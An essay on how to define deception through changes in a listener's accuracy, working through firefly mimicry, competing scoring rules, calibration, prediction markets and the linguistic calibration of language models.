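At first only mates flash, so males treat a flash as a certain sign of a mate. The first mimics exploit this, and their flashes lower the probability a male assigns to a predator to 0. Once the prey adapt, a male can infer from a flash only that the patch isn't empty. A mate is still twice as likely as a predator, but the flash now doubles the probability he assigns to a predator, from 1/6 to 1/3. A predator's flash therefore makes his prediction more accurate by one bit, yet he may still approach and be eaten. Approaching is his best response if the harm of being eaten is less than twice the benefit of mating.

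The predators always flash, so by the earlier argument their flash can't lower the probability that a predator is there. Comparing the flash with silence doesn't help, because an adapted male who saw no flash would conclude that the patch was empty. Nor does comparing it with the time before mimicry, when seeing a flash or not seeing one gave males an average of 0.92 bits about what was in the patch. With mimicry they get a full bit, because a dark patch no longer contains a predator, even though the males are in more danger.

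Scoring the male only on whether the patch contains a mate does restore the verdict. The predator's flash then lowers his credence in the truth, that there is no mate, from 2/3 to 1/3, a loss of one bit. Mimicry also halves the average information he gets about mates, from 0.92 to 0.46 bits. This question groups predators with empty patches, since neither is a mate. Predators flash and empty patches stay dark, so patches without a mate no longer all produce the same signal.

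One of the essay's readers made a similar point about people. Suppose 98% of people are truthful, half of them good and half evil, and the other 2% are evil liars. Someone who says "I'm good" raises the probability that she is an evil liar from 2% to 4%, but lowers the probability that she is evil from 51% to 4%. If she is an evil liar, her answer has made the listener more accurate about exactly what kind of person she is, but much less accurate about whether to trust her. He cares about the second question, but the definition of accuracy doesn't specify which question to use.

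Another reader imagined someone searching for an object that is equally likely to be in the north, east, south or west. Two thirds of witnesses point the right way and the rest point the opposite way. When the object is in the north and a hostile witness says "south", the seeker's credence in north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, but his credence in south rises to 2/3, so he walks directly away from the object. The witness has helped him by 0.42 bits on the logarithmic score, but his penalty on Brier's original score rises from 0.75 to 0.89, because that score also penalizes concentrating probability on one false answer.

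Under the Brier score, the predator's flash still does not count as deceptive in the firefly case as Davis sets it up, because it lowers the male's penalty from 1.06 to 0.89. It would count as deceptive if predators were rarer. For example, if the male initially assigned probabilities of 0.30 to a mate, 0.05 to a predator and 0.65 to nothing, the predator's flash would raise his penalty from 1.42 to 1.47. Whether the predator deceives would then depend on how common such predators are, which seems like the wrong basis for deciding.

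### Accepting the result, and taking it back

In their 2019 paper, Fallis and Lewis accept that the flash is deceptive when mimicry begins and stops being deceptive at equilibrium. They admit that the flash still seems deceptive at equilibrium, but think the alternatives are worse. If a signal could mislead without reducing accuracy, someone who turned over an empty cup could count as misled. If deception didn't require misleading anyone, it would include keeping people from learning something. They also cite Skyrms's remark that the flash is true if it means "I am the kind who sends this signal".

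This keeps the accuracy test intact, but it has a serious drawback. Only the prey's expectations change, while the predator's behaviour, its reason for flashing and what happens to the males it catches all stay the same. By the same reasoning, a swindler could stop deceiving people just by becoming widely known as a swindler.

By 2021, Fallis and Lewis had changed their minds and treated mimicry as a prototype of animal deception. They still say that a male who sees the flash learns something true, that he is dealing with either the real thing or a mimic. But they no longer hold that a shift in the receiver's probabilities is enough to determine whether he has been misled. To explain how the male is misled, they offer a new account of a signal's propositional content, meaning what it conveys about the world. They argue that earlier accounts of content and deception misclassify some signals.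 According to Artiga and Paternotte, the new account can even treat twigs as "degenerate senders", so that a stick insect's resemblance to a twig counts as signalling.

### Taking the meaning from cases of common interest

Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, also separate a signal's content from the information it carries. They describe each situation by the state that the sender sees and the context in which she meets the receiver. In some contexts the sender and receiver have the same interests, as when a *Photinus* female signals to a male of her own species. Skyrms and Barrett determine a signal's content only from the code that the sender and receiver settle on in those contexts.

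A *Photinus* female flashes when she is receptive and not otherwise, so the flash means "I am a receptive *Photinus* female". The flash is false when a *Photuris* female gives it, however well the prey have adapted. Likewise, "wolf" doesn't get its meaning from the boy who cried wolf, and "Louis Vuitton" doesn't get its meaning from people selling fake handbags, even if they use the name more than anyone else. Skyrms and Barrett suggest that people who write dictionaries follow this rule without stating it.

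Other theories of content also make the predator's flash untrue. In the account by Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, as Skyrms and Barrett apply it, a signal's content depends on the states in which signalling benefits both sender and receiver. Predators and mates both benefit from the male's approach, but he benefits only if he finds a mate, so the flash means that a mate is there. Ruth Millikan holds that a signal represents the conditions under which the receiver's response brings the benefit for which natural selection favoured that response. Withrington, in *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication*, agrees that Millikan's theory is right about the predator's flash, but argues that benefit alone often gives implausible meanings. He adds the requirement that a signal represent something that normally causes senders to give it.

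Skyrms and Barrett's rule needs a context of common interest, and they accept that it gives no answer without one. In the market, the rule works if some sellers want their customers to come back and therefore describe both sound and bad goods correctly. Their usage gives "sound" its ordinary meaning, so other sellers' claims that bad goods are "sound" are false. If every seller of bad goods lies, there may be no such context, in which case the rule can't identify this market as dishonest, even though it is the worst one.

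A signal may also lose its usefulness if deception becomes too common. Skyrms and Barrett simulated monkeys that first learn an alarm call and then learn to give it falsely to steal food. When the sender could safely lie a quarter of the time, it typically learned to do so and the alarm kept its meaning, but the lies eventually undermined the call if such chances were much more common. A definition that depends on honest use can survive many lies, as with the handbags, but only if enough honest encounters continue elsewhere.

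The bigger problem for the accuracy view is that the flash's falsity, rather than the change in the male's accuracy, now decides the case. The adapted male still becomes more accurate when he sees the predator's flash, and calling the flash false doesn't change his score. A defender could instead score an imaginary male who takes the flash at face value, and who would become certain of a mate and give the predator a probability of 0. Krauss does something similar by assuming that the audience trusts the speaker, so his account of lying avoids the problem of listeners who have learned to expect lies. But the score then measures what would happen to a trusting listener, and we need to know what the signal means before we can say what that listener would believe.

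### Codes as joint work

Martínez objects to judging signals one at a time. In information theory, an encoder turns a source into signals and a decoder turns the signals into an output. He argues that senders and receivers jointly build a channel in the same way, with the sender turning states into signals and the receiver turning signals into acts. He measures how badly the channel performs for each player by rescaling that player's payoffs so that the best outcome counts as 0 and the worst as 1.

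He applies this to Skyrms's game with terrestrial, amphibious and aquatic females. The equilibrium that suits the females best gives them an average payoff of 10 and the males 8.7. The one that suits the males best gives the males 10 and the females 4.7. A compromise halfway between the two gives females 7.3 and males 9.3. One call sends males to the beach, and the females and males can reach the compromise if terrestrial females use that call 70% of the time and amphibious females use it 30% of the time. When an amphibious female gives this call, the male's probability for her true type falls from 0.33 to 0.30. The call is misleading by both Skyrms's test and Fallis and Lewis's.

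Martínez finds it awkward to call this manipulation, since the code is fair to both sides. He adds that males can also exploit females, by refusing to act in ways that suit the females. In the equilibrium that is best for males, females do badly because of how males respond, but nobody calls the males deceptive.

This is a good reason not to condemn a policy because one of its messages lowers a receiver's accuracy. It helps less with the firefly, because Martínez's players share enough interests to prefer some code over none, whereas a predator and its prey wouldn't communicate at all if mates didn't use the same flash. Treating the code as a joint product would make the predator a partner in an arrangement that it only exploits. His approach therefore corrects some mistaken accusations of deception but doesn't explain why the mimic is deceptive.

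### What the signal is optimized for

Davis replies in *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”* (2021) that, even in a shared code, we can distinguish signals optimized to reflect the world from signals optimized to control other people's decisions. His example is a health agency that advises the public against buying masks during a shortage so that doctors can get them. The agency's advice is designed to produce a certain action whether or not masks protect the people who wear them, even though we could describe the agency as improving the channel between states and actions. One reader answered that the agency would lose credibility and have less influence the next time it gave advice, an effect that a model of a single exchange leaves out.

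The philosopher Vladimir Krstić favours a related view, on which a state is deceptive if its function is to mislead and it does mislead. If misleading someone means making him less accurate, the adapted firefly's flash still doesn't count as deceptive, because it doesn't mislead. Davis avoids this result by looking at why the flash persists. In *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, he argues that the predator's use of the flash tends to make the shared code less accurate, and compares deception to a hole, which can exist only in some material.

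This gives the intuitive verdict, but Davis's description of it isn't quite right. By the figures in his own example, mimicry makes males more accurate about what is in the patch. The mimic's flash persists because males approach it, whatever that does to their accuracy. But being optimized to control behaviour doesn't separate deceptive signals from honest ones, since mates' flashes also persist because males approach them, and alarm calls persist because others flee.

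A better way to separate them is to ask what the receiver would do if he knew exactly who was signalling. A male would still approach a flash he knew came from a mate, but he would avoid one he knew came from a predator. This resembles the earlier condition that a message should still work once the listener knows why the speaker chose it. There, the listener only needed to know the speaker's general policy. That isn't enough here, because adapted males already respond as well as they can to the general policy and still get eaten.

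Asking about the individual case raises a problem too. An amphibious female who shares a call with terrestrial ones also depends on the male not knowing her type, since he would take her to the water if he knew. Fallis and Lewis deny that she deceives him, as does Godfrey-Smith. To distinguish her from the predator, we have to say that her call means only that she is one of two types, whereas the predator's flash means that a mate is there.

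## Which questions count, and which score

A predatory firefly's flash makes an adapted male more accurate about whether a patch of forest holds a mate, a predator or nothing, but less accurate about whether it holds a mate. Under the accuracy view, we therefore can't judge a message until we choose a question. If the question has more than two possible answers, we must also choose a score, because scores that agree on yes-or-no questions can then disagree about whether the message improved accuracy.

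### How grouping the answers reverses the verdict

In the earlier example, an evil liar says "I'm good". She is one of the 2% of people who are evil and lie, while everyone else tells the truth and is as likely to be good as evil. Her statement lowers the listener's credence that she is evil from 51% to 4%, a loss of 3.70 bits on the logarithmic score if the question is whether she is good or evil. But it raises the listener's credence that she is an evil liar from 2% to 4%, a gain of 0.97 bits if the question is whether she is a good truth-teller, an evil truth-teller or an evil liar.

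These results are consistent, because the score for the three types is a sum of two parts:

log₂ P(evil liar) = log₂ P(evil) + log₂ P(liar, if evil)

Her answer lowers the first part by 3.70 bits. It raises the second by 4.67 bits, because honest evil people admit to being evil, so the listener now knows that if she is evil, she is a liar. But he has almost stopped believing that she is evil. Knowing which kind of evil person she would be doesn't help him decide whether to be her friend, yet the score for the three types counts it in full.

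If a listener knows how people talk, a message improves his logarithmic score when people who fit the true answer send it more often than people overall. In this example, 51% of people say "I'm good". Every evil liar says it, but only 4% of all evil people do. The definition therefore counts an evil liar's "I'm good" as truthful if the question gives evil liars their own category, but not if it groups them with honest evil people.

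One reader of *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* objected that strategic evil people would all lie. Everyone would then say "I'm good" and the listener would stay at 51%, so the lie would not make him less accurate on either question. Someone replied that some evil people may be willing to kick puppies but not to lie. The lie in the example makes the listener less accurate on the simpler question only because most of the evil people there are honest.

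### When the scores disagree

The choice of score can matter a great deal, as it does for the hostile witness who points south when the object is in the north. From his answer, the seeker correctly learns that the object isn't in the east or west, but also comes to favour south over north. The next table separates these effects using Brier's original formula.

| | North (true) | South | East | West | Logarithmic score | Brier penalty |
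|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | −2.00 | 0.75 |
| East and west ruled out | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| South favoured | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | −1.58 | 0.89 |

Both scores count ruling out east and west as an improvement and favouring south as a setback. The scores differ on whether the seeker improves overall because only the Brier score penalizes him for putting so much credence on one wrong direction. They agree on narrower questions. He improves by both scores on whether the object is in the north, and gets worse by both on whether it is in the south.

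This example favours the Brier score, since the witness has sent the seeker the wrong way. But Lewis and Fallis, in *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism*, develop an objection to that score, which they first published in 2016. Suppose Tom, Dick or Harry committed a murder, and a detective's credences are 1/7 for Tom, who did it, and 3/7 for each of the others. She then finds evidence that clears Harry but doesn't distinguish between the other two. Her credences become 1/4 for Tom, 3/4 for Dick and 0 for Harry. Her Brier penalty rises from 1.10 to 1.13, but her logarithmic score improves by 0.81 bits.

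The problem can persist through a whole investigation. If the detective thinks each of ten innocent suspects is three times as likely to be guilty as the real murderer, her penalty starts at 1.03. It rises each time she clears a suspect until it reaches 1.13 with one innocent suspect left, then drops to 0 when she clears him. Lewis and Fallis think that any measure with this result must be wrong, because eliminating false hypotheses is a large part of how science makes progress. They propose a principle called Elimination, under which ruling out a falsehood while keeping the other credences in the same proportions must count as an improvement, unless the credence in the truth is 0.

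The objection also affects their account of deception. They argued that turning over an empty cup can't mislead anyone, and that all the proposed measures agree on this. But that agreement depends on the passer-by starting with equal credences. If he starts with the detective's credences, turning over the empty cup is misleading by the Brier score.

### Why no score can settle it

A third well-known score, the spherical score, divides the credence in the true answer by the square root of the sum of the squared credences. A perfect score is 1. The spherical score satisfies Elimination, as the logarithmic score does, but it also depends on how a person spreads credence over the false answers. The table compares the three scores on four cases, with the credence in the truth listed first.

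| Case | Before | After | Logarithmic | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence clears Harry | (1/7, 3/7, 3/7) | (1/4, 3/4, 0) | better | worse | better |
| A speaker shifts all the suspicion of Harry onto Dick | (1/7, 3/7, 3/7) | (1/7, 6/7, 0) | unchanged | worse | worse |
| The hostile witness says "south" | (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4) | (1/3, 2/3, 0, 0) | better | worse | worse |
| The evil liar says "I'm good" | (0.02, 0.49, 0.49) | (0.04, 0.96, 0) | better | worse | better |

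Most people would probably say that only the evidence about Harry improves matters. The logarithmic score does badly by this standard. Under it, even framing Dick doesn't count as misleading, provided the listener suspects Tom as much as before. The Brier score is wrong only about Harry, and the spherical score only about the liar.

A better formula could not get both of those cases right. The liar's remark rules out one false possibility, that she is evil and honest, and leaves the other two in the proportion 2 to 49. If the detective's credences in Tom, Dick and Harry had been 0.02, 0.49 and 0.49, clearing Harry would have changed them in the same way. Any score that depends only on credences and on which answer is true must therefore be the same in both cases. To count the liar's remark as untruthful without also counting the detective's evidence as untruthful, we have to choose a different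 question for at least one of them.

The same is true of the firefly. Once the prey have adapted, a flash rules out an empty patch but does not change the odds of a mate versus a predator. Under the Brier score, the predator's flash is misleading when predators are rare, but for the same reason that clearing Harry is a step backward.

### Replies to the objection

Defenders of the Brier score can answer that the detective's expected penalty, calculated from her own credences, falls whenever she clears someone. Lewis and Fallis accept this but say that a measure of accuracy must also correctly reflect whether she has actually moved closer to the truth. Their answer matters for their own account of deception, which uses the actual effect of a signal. It matters less for Krauss's account, partly because he uses expected damage and partly because he scores the listener only on the claim that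 the speaker asserts. Someone who hears that Harry is innocent becomes more accurate about Harry by every score.

Dunn (2019), in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, argues that some falsehoods are closer to the truth than others, so ruling out a close one can be a loss. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol all went to a party. A listener is 80% sure that Bob and Carol went without Ann, and 19% sure that Ann went alone. He divides the last 1% equally among the three other combinations that include Ann. When someone truthfully tells him that Ann went, he becomes 95% sure that she went alone. With Dunn's figures, the true combination becomes five times as probable, a gain of 2.32 bits. But the listener's credence that Bob went falls from 81% to 3%, and so does his credence that Carol went. If we score him on each guest separately and add up the scores, he loses 6.9 bits.

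Lewis and Fallis reply that Elimination concerns accuracy alone, not closeness to the truth in Dunn's sense, and that Tom, Dick and Harry are equally far from one another. This saves the principle, but the party case is still a natural example of a true statement that misleads. Most people would say the listener now has a worse idea of who was there, even though he has ruled out a falsehood.

Dunn also defends the Brier score's result in Harry's case, because the evidence concentrates the detective's credence on one wrong suspect. Lewis and Fallis grant that concentration can do harm, as when suspicion of Harry moves entirely to Dick. They deny that this harm can outweigh the benefit of clearing Harry when the evidence raises the credences in Tom and Dick by the same factor, as it does here. Someone who measures changes in credence by differences instead of ratios will find this less convincing.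 If the detective's credences in Tom, Dick and Harry move from (0.001, 0.4995, 0.4995) to (0.002, 0.998, 0), her credence in Tom rises by a thousandth and her credence in Dick by almost half. Park, in *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness*, also considers Lewis and Fallis's conclusions hasty.

The logarithmic score satisfies Elimination only if the question is "Who did it?" Suppose we instead add up the detective's logarithmic scores on whether Tom did it, whether Dick did it and whether Harry did it. If her credences go from (1/13, 6/13, 6/13) to (1/7, 6/7, 0), she gains 0.89 bits on the single question but loses 0.13 bits on the three separate ones. Lewis and Fallis prove that every strictly proper score has this problem if it adds up penalties for separate claims and treats truth and falsehood symmetrically. Such a score penalizes being certain of one falsehood and rejecting another more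 than being half sure of both. When the credence in the truth is tiny, clearing Harry amounts to moving from half sure of both to certain of one, which increases the penalty.

### The case for each score

The philosopher James Joyce, in *Accuracy and Coherence*, gives several arguments for the Brier score as a measure of pure accuracy. One is the economist Reinhard Selten's argument from neutrality. Suppose one theory gives a 50% chance of rain, another gives 90%, and one of them is right. Selten thinks a fair measure should put the wrong theory equally far from the truth whichever theory is wrong. On the Brier score, the wrong theory's expected penalty is 0.16 higher than the right theory's in either case. On the logarithmic score, the expected extra penalty is 0.53 bits for the 50% theory if 90% is right, but 0.74 bits for the 90% theory if 50% is right.

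Joyce finds this convincing as long as we set aside how informative the claims are. For communication, it means leaving a listener too unsure is as bad as making him too confident by the same amount. That is a reasonable default, but a listener about to act on near certainty has good reason to want a score that penalizes overconfidence more. Joyce also cites a proof by the statistician Leonard Savage that, under certain conditions, only squared distance can grade both estimates of probabilities and credences in plain facts, but he doesn't think the Brier score is right for every purpose.

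Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew went further and used squared distance, the measure behind the Brier score, to derive the main rules of rational belief. Their *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II* (2010) has a consequence that surprised many philosophers: the usual rule for uncertain evidence conflicts with the aim of minimizing inaccuracy unless they add a further assumption. Levinstein, in *Leitgeb and Pettigrew on Updating*, takes this as a reason to reject the Brier score in favour of measures such as the logarithmic score.

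In Levinstein's example, you are 95% sure that a car behind a door is blue rather than red, and you give ghosts a 0.05% chance of existing. You think the two are unrelated. The door opens, and in fairly good light you become 99% sure that the car is red. If you choose the new credences that your old ones expect to get the best Brier score, you add the same amount to "red car, ghosts" as to "red car, no ghosts", which raises your credence in ghosts to 47%. If you use the logarithmic score instead, you multiply both by the same factor, and your credence in ghosts stays at 0.05%. If you had become completely certain that the car was red, it would have stayed at 0.05% under both scores.

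This is a serious problem for anyone who wants one score to govern all changes of belief, but a less serious one for using the Brier score to judge messages. A listener who doubts a speaker still learns for certain that she said the words, so he can update by ordinary conditionalization, on which the two scores agree. We can measure the result with the Brier score without accepting the update it implies in the ghost example.

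### Letting decisions choose the score and the question

Levinstein later gave up looking for one correct score. His *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility* (2017) argues that the right score for a person depends on the decisions she expects to face. The spherical score gives the most weight to decisions that turn on credences near 50%, such as whether to cancel a picnic, whereas the logarithmic score gives the most to decisions that turn on very high or very low credences. A homeowner buying fire insurance cares a great deal whether the risk is 1% or 0.01%, but not whether it is one in a million or one in ten million, so even the logarithmic score fits her decision imperfectly.

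The choice of score can affect which of two honest informants is more helpful. Suppose a fan gives her team a 50% chance of having won. One friend can always tell her who pitched, which moves her credence to 75% or 25%. Another has a 20% chance of knowing the result and otherwise tells her nothing. Her expected Brier penalty is 0.1875 with the first friend and 0.20 with the second. Her expected logarithmic penalty is 0.81 bits with the first and 0.80 with the second, so the ranking reverses. Some comparisons don't depend on the score. An expert who will announce either 80% or 20% is more informative than one who will announce either 60% or 40%, whatever decisions the fan faces.

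A decision can also determine which question counts. Levinstein treats choosing one act over another as a bet that we are in one of the possibilities where that act turns out better. Befriending someone is then a bet that she is good. For that bet, honest and dishonest evil people count as the same answer, so the liar's "I'm good" is misleading by every score.

The reader who invented the hostile witness proposed a related test, which checks whether a signal moves the receiver's estimate of an act's value in the wrong direction. Suppose the seeker gets 1 for walking toward the object, 0 for walking away from it and 1/2 for walking at right angles to it. The witness's answer raises the seeker's estimate for going south from 0.50 to 0.67, though going south is worth 0, and lowers his estimate for going north from 0.50 to 0.33, though going north is worth 1.

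The firefly fits this proposal too. If mating is worth 1 to a male and being eaten is worth −1, a flash raises his estimate of the value of approaching from 1/6 to 1/3. When the flash comes from a predator, the true value is −1, so the flash moves his estimate further from it. Unlike the result under the Brier score, this result doesn't depend on how rare predators are, as long as they are rare enough for approaching a flash to be worthwhile.

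But the same method rules out some innocent messages. Suppose the passer-by at the cup game has bet that the ball is not under the first cup, and it is under the second. If someone truthfully tells him that the third cup is empty, his credence that he will win falls from 2/3 to 1/2. The call shared by terrestrial and amphibious females has a similar effect. The male does better in the water than on the beach if the caller is amphibious or aquatic. When she is amphibious, her call lowers his credence that he will do better in the water from 2/3 to 1/2.

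An informant who knew about the bet and mentioned the third cup to shake the passer-by's confidence would be paltering, while one who didn't know about the bet would just be telling him what was under the cup. If the question is chosen according to the listener's decision, both informants get the same score, so the score measures the effect on his choice but not whether the informant intended it.

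### Whether this still measures truthfulness

A more general proposal is to score the listener on many questions and give more weight to those that matter to him. Levinstein would give more weight to whether it will rain than to whether the Sahara has an odd number of grains of sand. Joyce presents a consideration in favor of such weighting, that being confident of an important truth seems "more right" than being equally confident of a trivial one, and a consideration against it, that higher stakes don't bring a belief closer to the facts.

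Unrestricted weights can make the score meaningless. Lewis and Fallis imagine a Brier score that gives full weight to whether squirrels eat nuts and a millionth of that weight to everything else. They point out that this score is strictly proper but doesn't measure a person's actual inaccuracy. Under this score, a speaker could tell a listener one truth about squirrels, mislead him about everything else, and still count as truthful.

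There is a further difficulty if a question's importance depends on its answer, as Levinstein (2018), in *An objection of varying importance to epistemic utility theory*, points out. Ordinary scores then stop being proper. Suppose we multiply a listener's Brier penalty by nine if a mushroom turns out to be poisonous, because that is when his error matters most. A speaker who gives poison a 10% chance expects him to have a penalty of

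0.1 × 9(1 − r)² + 0.9r² = 0.9[(1 − r)² + r²]

if his credence is r. This is lowest at r = 0.5, so she would expect to make him most accurate by persuading him that the mushroom was as likely as not to kill him. A score intended to measure truthfulness would reward a large exaggeration.

The speaker doesn't need to exaggerate if the stakes affect the listener's decision instead of his score. If eating a poisonous mushroom is nine times as bad as wasting a good one, he should throw away any mushroom he thinks is more than 10% likely to be poisonous. The speaker can tell him her real credence and let him apply that threshold.

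Basing the score on a single decision causes the opposite problem. In another of Levinstein's examples, Alice takes an umbrella if her credence in rain is above 0.4. If she bases no other decision on that credence, 0.45 and 0.99 are equally good, because she takes the umbrella either way. Someone could mislead her into raising her credence from 0.45 to 0.99 on a day that stays dry without worsening her score. Such a score is proper but not strictly proper. Averaging over every possible threshold makes it strictly proper, since any change in her credence could then affect what she does.

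This is a reasonable place to draw the line between accuracy and benefit, because a score that ignores large changes in belief when they don't affect today's choice measures benefit. Levinstein argues that his broader scores are still epistemic in a derivative sense, because they measure a credence's value before its owner knows what she will use it for. But under these scores, the harm done by a lie still depends partly on the listener's plans. Two people with the same credences could hear the same lie and come to believe it equally, yet the one with more at stake would count as more misled. It would be clearer to say that the lie misled them equally and harmed one of them more. Sumers and colleagues make a similar distinction by using separate terms for truthfulness and usefulness in their model.

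Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler argue in *Epistemic Decision Theory’s Reckoning* that philosophers who separate the value of accurate beliefs from people's preferences undermine their own justification for assigning numbers to that value. If this is right, a defender of the accuracy view can still say that a listener moved further from the truth on a yes-or-no question, but has less basis for saying how much further, or for weighing a gain on one question against a loss on another.

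The listener's interests can determine which question counts without determining the score. In the example of the evil liar, the listener asked whether she was good, so we can judge her answer on that question without knowing whether he wanted a friend or a business partner. The question has to be settled before she answers. Otherwise she could later choose the question of which of the three types she was, and correctly point out that she had doubled his credence in her actual type. The male firefly can't ask a question, so to say that the predator misled him, we have to infer the question from what he needs to know.

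## Calibration, and speakers rewarded for a listener's forecasts

A single message can be graded with just a question and a score. But people usually judge a regular forecaster by her calibration, which is how closely the probabilities she states match how often the events happen. If she is calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days when she says there is a 70% chance of rain. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts, because a single event either happens or doesn't. Calibration is also different from improving a listener's predictions, since a speaker can be perfectly calibrated without making anyone's forecast more accurate.

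### Three forecasters

Murphy, who distinguished the consistency, quality and value of forecasts, published a way to split the average Brier penalty in 1973. Sort the days into groups by the probability the forecaster stated. For each group, write w for its share of all days, f for the stated probability and o for the proportion of its days on which it rained. Write ō for the proportion of all days on which it rained. Then

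average Brier penalty = Σ w(f − o)² − Σ w(o − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

The first term is the penalty for poor calibration. The second is resolution, which measures how well her forecasts separate wetter days from drier ones, and it reduces the total penalty. The third is the uncertainty of the weather itself, which she can't change.

Suppose it rains on half of all days. Speaker A always gives a 50% chance of rain. Speaker B says 80% on half of the days and 20% on the rest, and it rains on 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. Speaker C sorts the days as B does but says 95% and 5%.

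| Speaker | Calibration penalty | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B: 80% or 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| C: 95% or 5% | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.1825 |

A is calibrated but tells nothing new to a listener who already knows how often it rains. C is overconfident, but a listener who starts at 50% and adopts her figures still improves by 0.0675. In general, such a listener improves by the speaker's resolution minus her calibration penalty, so she misleads him on average only if the penalty is larger. For example, a speaker who says 95% or 5% but picks the right side only 60% of the time has a resolution of 0.01 and a calibration penalty of 0.1225, so he would do better to ignore her.

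The logarithmic score penalizes overconfidence more heavily. It gives B's listener an average gain of 0.28 bits and C's listener only 0.08. If C said 97% and 3% instead, her listener would lose 0.05 bits on average.

C's fault is also easy to correct. A listener who has followed her record can treat her 95% as 80%, and then he does as well as B's listener. A's listener can't make a similar correction, because A's forecasts are the same on wet and dry days. Poor resolution is harder to correct than poor calibration because the forecasts contain little information to begin with.

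A speaker who cared only about calibration could improve it by misleading people. Suppose she has said 80% on eight days and it rained on all eight. If she now says 80% on two days when she knows it will stay dry, her 80% forecasts become perfectly calibrated, but listeners who believe her have a squared error of 0.64 on each of those two days.

### What "likely" means

A calibrated speaker can still leave a listener miscalibrated, especially by using words instead of numbers. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists three official meanings of "likely": 66–90% at the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and 60–90% at NATO. Ordinary readers also differ. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, one person may take the word to mean a chance of at least 50% and another at least 75%.

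Suppose B says "likely" when she means 80% and "unlikely" when she means 20%. One listener takes these words to mean 65% and 35%, and another takes them to mean 95% and 5%. Both get an average penalty of 0.1825, the same as if they had adopted C's figures. NATO's definition of "likely" would allow 65%, and the climate panel's would allow 95%.

The differences are larger in medicine. Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, reviewed 33 studies of how laypeople understand words for probability. Average readings of "rare" ranged from 7% to 21% across studies, and those of "common" from 34% to 71%. The European Commission's guidelines for drug labels reserve "rare" for side effects with a probability between 0.01% and 0.1%, but readers take it to mean 10%, by the pooled estimate. A leaflet that follows the guidelines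 can therefore lead a typical reader to expect a side effect at least a hundred times as often as it occurs. This error adds only about 0.01 to the reader's average Brier score, but it could make someone refuse the drug. In 10 of the 12 groups that researchers asked, most people wanted numbers, alone or with words.

"Possible" is especially unreliable. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that people use and interpret it to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%, and that they read probability words as meaning higher probabilities when the event is common. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) note that human readings of "possible" fall into two clusters, one near zero and one near 50%. They also asked 19 language models to put numbers on eleven probability expressions. The models ranked the expressions as people do, but gave "possible" an average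 of about 51%, compared with 37% for people.

Words can lose resolution (how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones) as well as calibration. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to read a language model's explanation of its answer and estimate the probability that the answer was right. The researchers measured the model's own confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Given a right answer and a wrong one, the models' confidence was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. Readers' confidence was higher for the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, little better than guessing. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

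When Steyvers and colleagues selected responses whose wording matched the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" for low confidence, readers' estimates became better calibrated and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. The models they tested are now old, but *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that current models are still overconfident on average, particularly on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones.

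### Paying for the change in a forecast

If the aim is to improve a listener's forecast, an obvious idea is to pay speakers for doing so. The economist Robin Hanson devised a market that works this way. As *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) explains, the market keeps a public probability for each outcome, and traders take turns changing it. Once the outcome is known, each trader receives

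payment = b × log₂(probability after her trade / probability before it)

Both probabilities are those assigned to the outcome that occurred, and b sets the size of the stakes. This is the accuracy view's general formula, paid in money. The market price replaces the listener's credence, and the previous price is the baseline.

Suppose the price of rain is 0.5, one trader raises it to 0.8, and a second lowers it to 0.6. With b set to 1, the first gains 0.68 if it rains and loses 1.32 if it doesn't. The second loses 0.42 if it rains and gains 1.00 if it doesn't. Their combined payoff is the same as a single trader's would be for moving the price from 0.5 to 0.6. Each trader in effect pays the previous trader's score, so the sponsor pays only for the total improvement and can lose at most 1 in this market.

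The logarithmic score is proper, so a trader who considers only her current payment does best by moving the price to her own credence. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), which uses this rule for markets where AI systems trade, calls this the "myopically optimal price". But a trader who expects to trade again may do better by misleading the others first. *The Strategy of Experts for Repeated Predictions* (2017) studies experts in this position.

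Suppose the market price for rain is 0.5, and a trader knows that the chance of rain is 80%. She would earn 0.28 bits on average by moving the price straight to 0.8. Instead she lowers it to 0.2, and another trader, who takes this as good evidence of a dry day, lowers it further to 0.1. She then raises it to 0.8. Her two trades earn 1.04 bits on average, and he loses 0.77 on average. The final price is as accurate as if she had been honest from the start, but she has profited by correcting an error that she caused.

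The rule bases payment on the price, not the reasons behind it, so a trader can profit without explaining them. *Evidence Markets* (2026) extends the rule to traders who submit evidence along with their probabilities, and adjusts the payments when new evidence improves the quality of what the market has collected.

### Training a model through its readers' forecasts

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, applied the same idea to language models. A model's paragraph may contain many claims, some of them hedged in words, so it has no single probability to check. Band and colleagues look at the reader instead. Someone reads a text z, later faces a question x, and gives each possible answer a probability, which makes up his forecast f(x, z). The model is linguistically calibrated for that reader if his forecasts are calibrated. In the strictest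 version, for every forecast p that he might make,

average of 1_y over the cases where f(x, z) = p is p

where 1_y assigns 1 to the correct answer and 0 to the others. If he often gives an answer 40% after reading the model's text, that answer should be right 40% of the time. Because the definition refers to a particular reader, a model that writes "likely" could be calibrated for one person and not for another.

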